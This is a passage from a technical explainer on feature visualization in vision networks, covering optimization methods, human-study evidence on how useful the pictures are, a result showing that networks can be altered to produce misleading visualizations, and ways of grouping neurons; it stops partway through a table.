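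Now suppose the neuron outputs the larger of two linear responses, $a(x) = \max(u \cdot x,\, v \cdot x)$, with *u* = (1, 0), *v* = (0, 2) and images of length 1. The best image is (0, 1), which gives an activation of 2. But at the starting image (0.95, 0.31), the two responses are 0.95 and 0.62. Because the first is larger, the gradient is *u* and the search brightens only the first pixel. It ends at (1, 0) with an activation of 1. A search from (0.6, 0.8) ends at (0, 1) instead. Which of the neuron's two preferences appears depends on the starting image, and a viewer can't tell from the finished picture that there is another.

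In this toy case, a few random restarts would probably find both preferences. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each neuron and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. Each neuron may have had only one preference, or starting from random noise may tend to lead to the same preference even when a neuron has several. The second possibility matters for larger networks, where many neurons have several preferences.

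### Why the result looks like noise

On a large classifier, the basic procedure usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only noise.

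One reason is that the activation doesn't measure whether an image could be a photograph. Almost all possible images are noise, and training included almost none of them. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high also has 150,528 values to adjust, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large rise in activation if each has the right sign.

That explains why noise can work, but not why it is so fine-grained. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspect that the fine grain comes from pooling and from filters that skip pixels as they move, without claiming to understand it fully. AlexNet's first layer shows how this could happen. Its 11-pixel filters move four pixels at a time, so along any row three filter positions cover some pixels and only two cover others. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every position that covers it, so the gradient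 tends to contain a pattern that repeats every four pixels, whatever the neuron responds to. Pooling makes the gradient even more uneven, because only the highest value in each neighbourhood passes any gradient back.

### Smoothing and random shifts

The most direct remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation of an image is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

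A 4 × 4 pixel checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) scores 24, because all 24 pairs of neighbouring pixels differ. An image of the same size with a black left half and a white right half scores only 4.

Blurring has a similar effect. The program blurs the image slightly before adding each gradient step, so fine detail fades unless the gradient keeps restoring it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined blurring with other new penalties to get more recognizable pictures at every layer. Both remedies also weaken real edges, because those are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels too. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour but preserves edges, reduces this damage somewhat.

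Random transformations also reduce the noise. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount. In effect, the search maximizes the neuron's average activation over many slightly altered copies of the image. A dog's ear excites the neuron even after it moves two pixels to the left. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid may not, so the search strengthens it only a little over many steps.

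### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make one side lighter than the other to fine ones that carry texture and noise. The Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues therefore ran gradient ascent on the waves after rescaling them to offset this difference in strength.

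To see what the rescaling does, write the amount of one wave in the image as $x_f = s_f z_f$, where $s_f$ is its typical strength in photographs and $z_f$ is the number that the search adjusts. If $g_f$ is the gradient with respect to $x_f$, a plain gradient step changes the image by

$$\Delta x_f = \varepsilon\, s_f^2\, g_f$$

A wave that is typically ten times weaker therefore grows 100 times more slowly under the same gradient. Fine detail can appear only if the gradient consistently reinforces it. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this just speeds up the search or also changes the result, because the pictures kept improving however long they ran the search.

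Their method combined the rescaled waves, a similar correction for colours, and random transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. On GoogLeNet, this produced much clearer images than earlier methods that worked directly on pixels, and it became the standard baseline for later methods.

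### Letting another network draw

Smoothing makes small areas look natural, but the whole picture may still be a scatter of pepper fragments instead of one pepper. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, had a second network draw the image. This generator *G* converts a code *h* of 4,096 numbers into a picture. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one of CaffeNet's later layers. The search adjusts the code while both networks stay frozen:

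$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[\,a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert\,\big]$$

A small change to the code alters the whole picture in a coordinated way, and the search can reach only pictures the generator can produce. The results look almost like photographs, but they might reflect what the generator tends to produce more than what excites the neuron.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies. For the first network, they cut each altered image into quarters and shuffled the quarters. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, yet its pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurry.

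So the generator does not turn everything into a clean photograph. But this is weaker evidence about small details, such as whether the grass in a picture of a lawn mower comes from the neuron or the generator. Nguyen and colleagues picked the settings that produced the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it excited the neuron, so a good-looking picture is not necessarily a better account of the neuron.

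The generator also worked for hidden neurons in the scene network that Zhou and colleagues had studied in 2014. The pictures mostly agreed with the descriptions people had written of those neurons, and sometimes added to them. For one neuron that people associated with television screens, the generator also produced pictures of people on television. It produced poor pictures of faces, and poor pictures for networks whose design differed much from CaffeNet's.

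### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

The 2017 recipe works much less well on newer networks such as ResNets and vision transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made pictures for every ImageNet class of a vision transformer and found that they had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Rescaling only slows the build-up of these waves, and in deep networks they eventually dominate the picture.

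Their method, MACO, does not let the strengths change at all. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the adjustable phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts waves back to pixels. MACO adjusts only the phases because, in experiments on human vision, people recognized objects mainly by phase. It needs only two random alterations, cropping and added noise, and Fel and colleagues ran it for 256 steps. MACO also averages the gradients from all the steps to find the areas that most affected the neuron's activation, and can make the rest of the picture transparent.

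Fel and colleagues checked whether other classifiers recognized the pictures. Given pictures made from a ResNet, VGG-16 named the intended class for 90% of those made with MACO and 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe. This is good evidence that the MACO pictures contain more than noise specific to the ResNet, although the test covered only output neurons, for which the correct class is known.

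More natural pictures also excited the neuron less. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise on one vision transformer, the average activation rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the pictures became less natural. MACO's fixed magnitudes could also hide what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that responds to fine mesh may need stronger fine waves than the average photograph has, and MACO cannot supply them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes have to depart from the natural spectrum.

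### Diffusion models and current practice

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and gradually removing it, have largely replaced the 2016 generator. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the prompt of a text-to-image model so that its pictures excite the chosen neuron. The prompt is a list of numbers that need not match any real words. Each step uses fresh noise, because otherwise the optimized prompt would work for only one picture. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) say that activation maximization had advanced little in recent years, partly because its pictures are hard to interpret. In *DEXTER*, they restrict the prompt to real words so that people can read it.

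But a prompt can only produce pictures that the text-to-image model associates with some prompt, and a neuron may respond to a texture or shape that is hard to describe. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave out the prompt. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds the gradient of the activation directly to each step of the diffusion process. It aims to draw images with probability

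$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where *p(x)* is how likely the diffusion model is to generate the image unaided and β sets the strength of the guidance. With β = 1, an image that raises the activation by 2 becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to other images. The method therefore produces a range of plausible images that excite the neuron, instead of the single most extreme one.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 learned combinations of neurons in DINOv3, a recent vision network. They tuned each method to reach similar activations and scored the pictures with an automatic measure of image quality. EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. The score measures how attractive a picture is and does not test whether it accurately shows what the network responds to. Zhou and colleagues also warn that favouring natural images could hide unnatural patterns that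 the network uses.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing a neuron's activation. For a hidden neuron, it takes the real image patches that excite the neuron most and records the distribution of their activations in earlier layers. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have the same distribution. A picture full of repeated eyes would not match, because it would have too many high activations. VITAL also weights activations by how much they contribute to the chosen neuron, so grass behind an animal has little effect on the picture if the neuron does not use it.

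On a ResNet-50, CLIP named the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. The comparison favours VITAL because it imitates real photographs of the class. This dependence is a more serious problem for a hidden neuron. If the patches VITAL imitates are misleading, its picture may be misleading in the same way, so it is a weaker check on a label that came from the same patches.

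The older methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) optimizes pixels with random transformations, total variation and a penalty on large pixel values. *Probing the Probes* uses the 2017 approach to compare two ways of finding the combination of neurons that represents a concept. One method learned from whole-image labels and the other from outlines. The first method's pictures of boats contained more water, which suggests that it had picked up more of the background.

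### Choosing what to maximize

The activation *a(x)* has to be a single number, but a convolutional neuron outputs a map. Researchers can maximize one position in the map or the average over all positions. Maximizing one position produces the pattern once, in the area that affects that position, and the rest of the image receives no gradient. Every extra copy of the pattern raises the average, so a picture made by maximizing the average often repeats the pattern from edge to edge. A picture covered in eyes therefore does not mean that the neuron responds to many eyes at once. Olah and colleagues used whole channels for most of their pictures.

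For an output neuron, one can maximize either the class's raw score or its probability. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, and Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the raw score. But a high raw score does not guarantee that the network will choose that class. Görgün and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of MACO's pictures to the class whose score MACO had maximized. One reason, according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, is that a picture for "hartebeest" also strongly excites the neuron for "impala", a similar antelope. To find what is unique to a neuron, they suggest maximizing its share of the activity in its layer.

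The target can also be a set of neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximize the summed activation of the neurons that contribute to a decision, and such joint pictures can help to judge whether a group is coherent. However, one neuron can dominate the sum. When Nguyen and colleagues tried to excite two output neurons together in their 2016 generator work, the one that was easier to excite often dominated, so "bell pepper" and "candle" might produce only a pepper. They fixed this by adding a penalty on the difference between the two activations.

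### Showing more than one facet

In the toy case, the starting image decided which preference appeared. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, use this deliberately. To show several facets of an output neuron, they take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class and proceed as follows:

1. Record the 4,096 activations that each photograph produces in a late layer.
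2. Compress these to 50 numbers and then to a position on a two-dimensional map, where similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start activation maximization from that blurry average.

For a hidden neuron, the method begins with the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that excite it most. The "grocery store" neuron produced separate pictures of rows of fruit, a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network classified some of the fruit pictures as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second, much as it does with real photographs of a fruit display. Starting from averaged images also improved the colours, because the search no longer mixed red and green peppers in one image.

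The method always produces ten pictures, even if only one kind of image excites the neuron, so someone still has to judge whether the differences between them matter. The averages also supply some of the pictures' colour and layout.

Olah and colleagues found a way that needs no photographs. They optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image *m*, they compute a table $G_m$ that records how strongly every pair of neurons in a layer fires at the same positions, which captures texture but ignores location. They then maximize the activations together with a diversity term:

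$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{G_m \cdot G_n}{\lVert G_m \rVert\,\lVert G_n \rVert}$$

The term is highest when the tables are least alike. For one neuron in GoogLeNet the pictures showed several kinds of ball, and for another they showed cats, foxes and cars, so the second is a good candidate for a polysemantic neuron. The term can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, similarly search for a batch of images that excite a neuron but differ as much as possible, to find which changes the neuron ignores.

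### Synthetic pictures and real photographs

Top-activating images are easier to obtain than synthetic pictures and look more natural. But if a neuron fires on images of lawn mowers standing on grass, those images may not reveal whether the grass matters. A synthetic picture starts without any grass, so grass should appear only if it raises the activation. This argument works best with weak constraints, since a generator trained on photographs may add grass just because lawn mowers often appear with it in the training data. The more natural a method makes its pictures look, the more it risks bringing back such coincidences.

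A synthetic picture can also show a pattern that is missing from the available photographs, which is more likely if the researcher cannot get the original training images. But the pattern may be so extreme that it never appears in ordinary use, and the picture doesn't show how the neuron behaves at moderate activations. Photographs can show the whole range, including images that barely excite the neuron. Researchers have tested experimentally whether people learn more from synthetic pictures than from photographs.

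Generated pictures are most useful alongside the photographs that excite the same neuron. For one GoogLeNet neuron, Olah and colleagues first generated a single picture, which had eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. When they added the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. The photographs that excited it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

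## How far can these pictures be trusted?

A feature visualization shows only what excites a neuron most, but most photographs excite the neuron weakly or moderately, and the next layer receives those weaker activations too. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that a feature that raises a neuron to 70% of its maximum may never appear in the visualization.

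Optimized images can also push activation far beyond the level any photograph produces. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran gradient ascent on a model that predicts human brain activity. Images optimized for a brain region that responds to faces raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. Across other regions, the images showed the expected progression from simple to complex patterns. An exaggerated picture can therefore show the right general kind of feature even if it doesn't resemble anything the system normally processes.

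The constraints that make a picture readable, known as regularization, are a separate problem. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it commits the researcher to an idea of what natural images look like before seeing the result. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues compares pictures that seven methods made for the same output neurons. Some show scattered pieces of bell pepper, which suggests the network has learned only the shiny green skin. The 2016 generator produced a more complete pepper, which suggests the network has learned the whole vegetable. Since the neuron is the same in both cases, at least part of the difference comes from the method.

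### Can people predict what the neuron will do?

If a picture is informative, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the neuron's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation in this way:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

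Borowski and colleagues measured this for hidden neurons in GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 recipe or real photographs.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had no references. The synthetic pictures helped, but photographs helped more and let people answer almost four seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. People did only slightly better on neurons chosen for their clear pictures than on random ones, so hand-picked examples in publications are probably not the main problem.

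One objection is that the comparison favoured photographs, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how networks handle natural images. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how people got the answers right. A person can match two photographs of a dog with a tennis ball without knowing whether the dog or the ball activates the neuron.

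Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed this shortcut in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed participants two copies of the same photograph, one with a plain square placed where it reduced the neuron's activation most, and the other with the square where it reduced activation least. Participants chose the copy that still excited the neuron more. This should be easier for someone who knows, for example, that the neuron responds to a dog's eye and not to the rest of its head. Synthetic pictures are supposed to be especially good at isolating such features.

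Fifty crowd workers were tested with each kind of reference:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic pictures | 66–67% |

The synthetic pictures thus raised scores by about seven percentage points, and they had no real advantage over photographs. Simply choosing the version that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since the two researchers who led the study did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. Some trials were hard because a square of fixed size can't isolate an eye very precisely. People also tended to do worse when the two versions excited the neuron to a similar degree.

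Newer pictures may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the occlusion test for MACO, and Görgün and colleagues ran a similar one with 42 people. For nine hidden neurons in a ResNet-50, people answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL's pictures, 89% with MACO's and 87% with the 2017 recipe's. But people had scored only 67% with the 2017 recipe's pictures in the earlier study, so these trials were probably much easier. The comparison also included only synthetic pictures, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's are more useful than photographs.

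### Larger networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task from Borowski and colleagues to test whether larger networks are easier to interpret, since with more neurons they could have a separate neuron for each feature. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 neurons in nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the networks had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

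People did not score higher for larger networks or for those trained on more data. With photographs as references, they scored around 80% for every network, and no higher for any of the newer networks than for GoogLeNet. Synthetic pictures were less useful than photographs for every network. They worked better than usual for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to an image that make a network misclassify it.

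The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme test photographs for two networks. The two photographs in each test had previously come from the very top and bottom of the neuron's activation range. The new ones started at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still excites the neuron more than 99% of photographs do. Yet accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. This is fairly direct evidence that the pictures help people recognize the images that excite a neuron most, but hardly help with images that excite it even a little less.

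Human experiments are too expensive to run on whole networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. A model trained to judge image similarity as people do takes the participant's place. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly exciting test photographs, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of references, and $s$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated chance of a correct answer is

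$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α adjusts how confident the estimate is. The neuron's score is the average over 20 such trials. These scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual neurons, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. They also predicted which untested neurons a new group of 236 people would find easy or hard.

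The automated test covered more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks and ranked GoogLeNet as the easiest to interpret. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The main scores use photographs as references, so they measure how recognizable the images that most strongly activate a neuron are, rather than the quality of synthetic pictures. Still, much of the early enthusiasm for feature visualization came from work on GoogLeNet, which now looks like an unusually favourable case.

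### Networks built to produce misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's picture can have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. Suppose someone wants a neuron *A* that fires on feathers in photographs but whose synthetic picture shows a donut. They start with an existing feather neuron *F* and an existing donut neuron *D*. They then train a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. This is easy, because activation maximization starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. Two more neurons, *B* and *C*, act as gates:

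$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

Here *k* is a very large constant. For a photograph, *E* is 1, which forces *B* to zero, so *A* behaves exactly like the feather neuron. During activation maximization, *E* is 0, which forces *C* to zero. The gradient then comes only from the donut neuron, so the search produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet. They could swap the neurons' pictures or make them show the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds weights that have no effect until a neuron's activation exceeds the levels that photographs produce. Synthetic pictures easily exceed those levels. In a ResNet-50, this method gave all 512 neurons in one layer almost the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

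Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like this. The practical danger is to outside auditors, such as regulators, who rely on pictures to inspect a network that a company could have altered.

### Are pictures and photographs processed alike?

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a milder version of the problem in an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a synthetic picture of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same neurons as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations from synthetic pictures and photographs at each layer, using a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

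The pictures scored about 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of cats had no more in common with the synthetic cat than with photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in simple features such as colour, but argue that it should match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

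The result is a good reason to doubt the pictures, although the scale may exaggerate the problem. Photographs of cats and pizzas share lighting, backgrounds and fine texture that synthetic pictures lack, so a synthetic cat could share some cat features with the photographs and still score 0. The test also covered only output neurons and the 2017 method. Methods such as VITAL, which match the activations of real images, would presumably do better, but passing the test would not prove that a picture is accurate.

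### What the theorem assumes

A better method might fix some of these problems, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that there is a limit. In their model, a user receives the image that excites a neuron most, the image that excites it least, and the activation for each. The user must then predict the activation for any other image. A user who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the neuron's range. No way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the neuron belongs to a trained neural network. There is also no guaranteed way to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

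A linear neuron with two pixels shows why. Let each pixel run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare these two neurons:

$$a(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2, \qquad a'(x) = 6x_1 + x_2$$

Both neurons reach their maximum of 7 when all the pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when all the pixels are black, so their pictures are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first neuron outputs 3, below the midpoint of 3.5, and the second outputs 6, well above it.

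This example depends on which images the search may use. If it compared only images of a fixed length, as Erhan and colleagues did, each neuron's picture would be proportional to its weights, and the two pictures would look different. For neurons that aren't linear, changing which images are allowed would not generally help. Geirhos and colleagues find guarantees only under strong assumptions. One example is that the neuron is a linear function of a single number. Another, for the easier question about top and bottom, is that the neuron's activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

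The theorem is about guarantees, so it applies even to the worst possible neuron and image. It doesn't show that pictures are usually misleading. Participants in the 2020 experiment predicted far better than chance, which suggests that real neurons are more regular than the theorem's worst case. But a researcher can't tell from the picture alone whether a particular neuron is regular.

### How researchers can still use them

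Most defenders of feature visualization never claimed that a picture is enough. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues recommend using pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion. On this view, a picture of pillows suggests that a neuron responds to pillows, and other experiments have to test that. Most of the criticism doesn't apply to this use of pictures, because hypotheses can be useful even if many turn out to be wrong.

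Offert recommends showing many pictures of each neuron instead of one. Experiments by Borowski and colleagues support this to some extent. With one strongly exciting image as a reference, people scored 64% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images, the scores rose to 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs, a much larger gain for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that there is no agreed way to decide how different the pictures should be.

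Olah and colleagues also advise combining synthetic pictures with photographs from the dataset. But in the occlusion experiment, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures did no better than people who saw only one kind. Perhaps they would need more practice to use both well. Geirhos and colleagues cite later work in which a neuron's top-activating images were manipulated, so photographs aren't a perfect safeguard against deliberate deception either.

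### Comparing a picture with a label

A network-dissection label and a synthetic picture rest on different evidence, so if they match, it is less likely that the concept bank or the regularizer alone produced the result.

Görgün and colleagues took the three late neurons in a ResNet-50 that contributed most to the answer "zebra" and named them from their pictures, which showed the stripes and texture of the coat. They did not use network dissection, but suppose it had labelled one of these neurons "striped". The photographs behind that label might leave some doubt about whether the neuron responds to stripes, the animal's shape or the surrounding grassland. A picture with stripes but no animal or grass would make the label more convincing, though a VITAL picture is a weaker check than one from the 2017 recipe.

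Agreement between network dissection and activation maximization would still cover only strong activations. Network dissection counts only the top 0.5% or 1% of a neuron's activations as firing, and activation maximization searches for images that produce even higher ones. Both methods could correctly show that a neuron responds strongly to stripes but miss whatever it responds to at moderate levels.

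The two could give different results for neuron 909 in the same network. MACO's picture of it mixed two unrelated things, which VITAL separated into a mattress and a race car. Network dissection gives each neuron at most one label, so it might label this one "bed" and leave out the cars. MACO's strange picture gives a researcher a reason to look further, which the label alone would not.

The next step would be to check photographs that excite the neuron to different degrees. If they include both mattresses and race cars, the neuron is polysemantic and "bed" describes only part of what it responds to. If they show only beds, the race car may come from the regularizer or from activations that photographs never produce, and the label better describes the neuron's ordinary behaviour. In the altered GoogLeNet, an extreme case of this, a label based on photographs would still be "feather" while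 the picture showed a donut. If the explanation is still unclear, researchers can edit the beds out of the photographs and measure whether the neuron still fires.

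## How are neurons sorted into groups with a shared meaning?

Labelling neuron 115 as responding to beds does not show how many other neurons also do. Researchers look for groups of neurons with a shared meaning in three main ways: they collect neurons with the same or related labels, sort neurons by eye, or turn each neuron into a list of numbers and let a program cluster the lists.

### Grouping by label

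The simplest approach is to group neurons that have the same label. This takes almost no extra work once the labels exist, but every labelling error carries over into the groups. This approach also separates neurons labelled "cat" from neurons labelled "dog", although someone studying how a network handles animals would want them together.

Massidda and Bacciu grouped related labels by connecting Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet, which arranges concepts from general to specific. The outline of "animal" combines the outlines of every dog, cat and other animal in the image, so a neuron can get the label "animal" even though nobody outlined animals as a single category. This raised the number of available concepts to 1,177.

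Two neurons in different layers are linked if their labels are similar enough on a standard measure of word similarity, and a group is any set of neurons connected by these links. One group in AlexNet has 27 neurons and six labels: clothing, garment, trouser, sweater, shirt and jersey. The groups depend heavily on the similarity cut-off, since a low one joins everything into one group and a high one leaves hardly any links. Two neurons with quite different labels may also share a group if a chain of links through other neurons connects them.

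Massidda and Bacciu also allow a neuron several labels, and therefore a place in several groups. For this they replace IoU with the share of a concept's area on which the neuron fires:

$$\text{share}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |L_c(x)|}$$

A neuron's IoU with a concept falls when the neuron fires on anything outside that concept, which lowers a polysemantic neuron's score for each of its concepts. The new measure has no such penalty. For neuron 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18, the best label by IoU was "house" (0.098). The best by the new measure was "bandstand" (0.631), followed by "pavilion" and "shed".

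The new measure has its own bias towards rare concepts, because a neuron that fires on few positions can cover all of a small concept but only a fraction of a large one. This may partly explain why "bandstand" scored so far ahead.

### Sorting by eye

Many neurons in the early layers respond to patterns that have no common name, so words work badly for grouping them. The Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*, sorted these neurons by eye instead. It covered the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of GoogLeNet, which it calls InceptionV1. The researchers looked at each neuron's feature visualization, its top-activating images, the neurons that feed it and the neurons it feeds, then put similar neurons into "families".

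Neurons in the same family often detect the same pattern at different angles or in different colours. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), one of the Circuits articles, studies a family that responds where fine detail on one side meets coarser detail on the other, a pattern that no ordinary concept bank has a label for. The ready-made label that best matched another neuron was "cat", but the researchers thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

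Sorting neurons by pictures alone would have put some in the wrong family. For example, one family in the fifth layer looks like edge or curve detectors in both the synthetic pictures and the photographs. But the weights showed that these neurons combine several cues, such as changes in colour and in the fineness of texture, to find the boundary between two objects.

The families still depend on the researchers' judgement, and another team might well have grouped the neurons differently. The researchers suspected that some families were "real" but called many others categories of convenience, and they spent only a few minutes each on many of the neurons.

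A family can also be incomplete, because sorting individual neurons misses any detector that is spread over several of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activations into learned patterns that may be spread over many neurons. The patterns included several curve detectors missing from the well-studied family of curve neurons.

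### SemanticLens: grouping by embedding

Sorting neurons by eye is slow, and the last block of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 output neurons. Maximilian Dreyer, Jim Berend and colleagues automated the sorting in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in August 2025. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute that led the work, notes that engineers must know and document what each of the more than four million parts of an Airbus A340-600 does, whereas the role of most neurons in a network is unknown.

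SemanticLens gives each neuron a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning:

1. Run the network on a large set of photographs and pick the 30 on which the neuron has the highest average activation.
2. Work backwards through the network to score how much each pixel contributed to the neuron's strongest response. Crop the photograph to the area that contains every pixel with at least 1% of the highest score.
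3. Feed each crop to a CLIP-type model, which converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding.
4. Average the 30 embeddings to get the neuron's vector.
5. Compare any two neurons by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

If $F(x_{k,i})$ is the embedding of neuron *k*'s *i*-th crop, the vector and the similarity are

$$v_k = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} F(x_{k,i}), \qquad s(k,j) = \frac{v_k \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

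The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Without cropping, a neuron for car wheels would get a vector for whole cars and the streets around them. Averaging over the crops then weakens whatever only a few of them share. In tests on ResNets, SemanticLens's labels stopped improving at about 20 images per neuron.

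Dreyer and colleagues point out that neurons with different meanings can look almost identical when they are compared by when they fire, without the embedding, much as CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron with a word. For example, a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes will both fire on photographs of faces, so one number per photograph hardly distinguishes them, even though crops of noses and crops of eyes are easy to tell apart.

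Dreyer and colleagues used photographs instead of activation maximization because synthetic pictures often look unlike anything in the training data. A CLIP-type model, which provides the embedding, also learned mostly from real images and may respond oddly to synthetic ones. They left the background in the crops because blacking it out might also have produced images unlike its training data. As a result, incidental details in the photographs, such as the grass around a lawn mower, can affect the embedding vector.

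### A worked example with four neurons

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the grouping works. Suppose neurons A, B, C and D have vectors that point at 0, 20, 90 and 100 degrees. A and B might respond to dogs, and C and D to cars. The similarity of each pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

| | A (0°) | B (20°) | C (90°) | D (100°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
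| A | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.94 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.98 |
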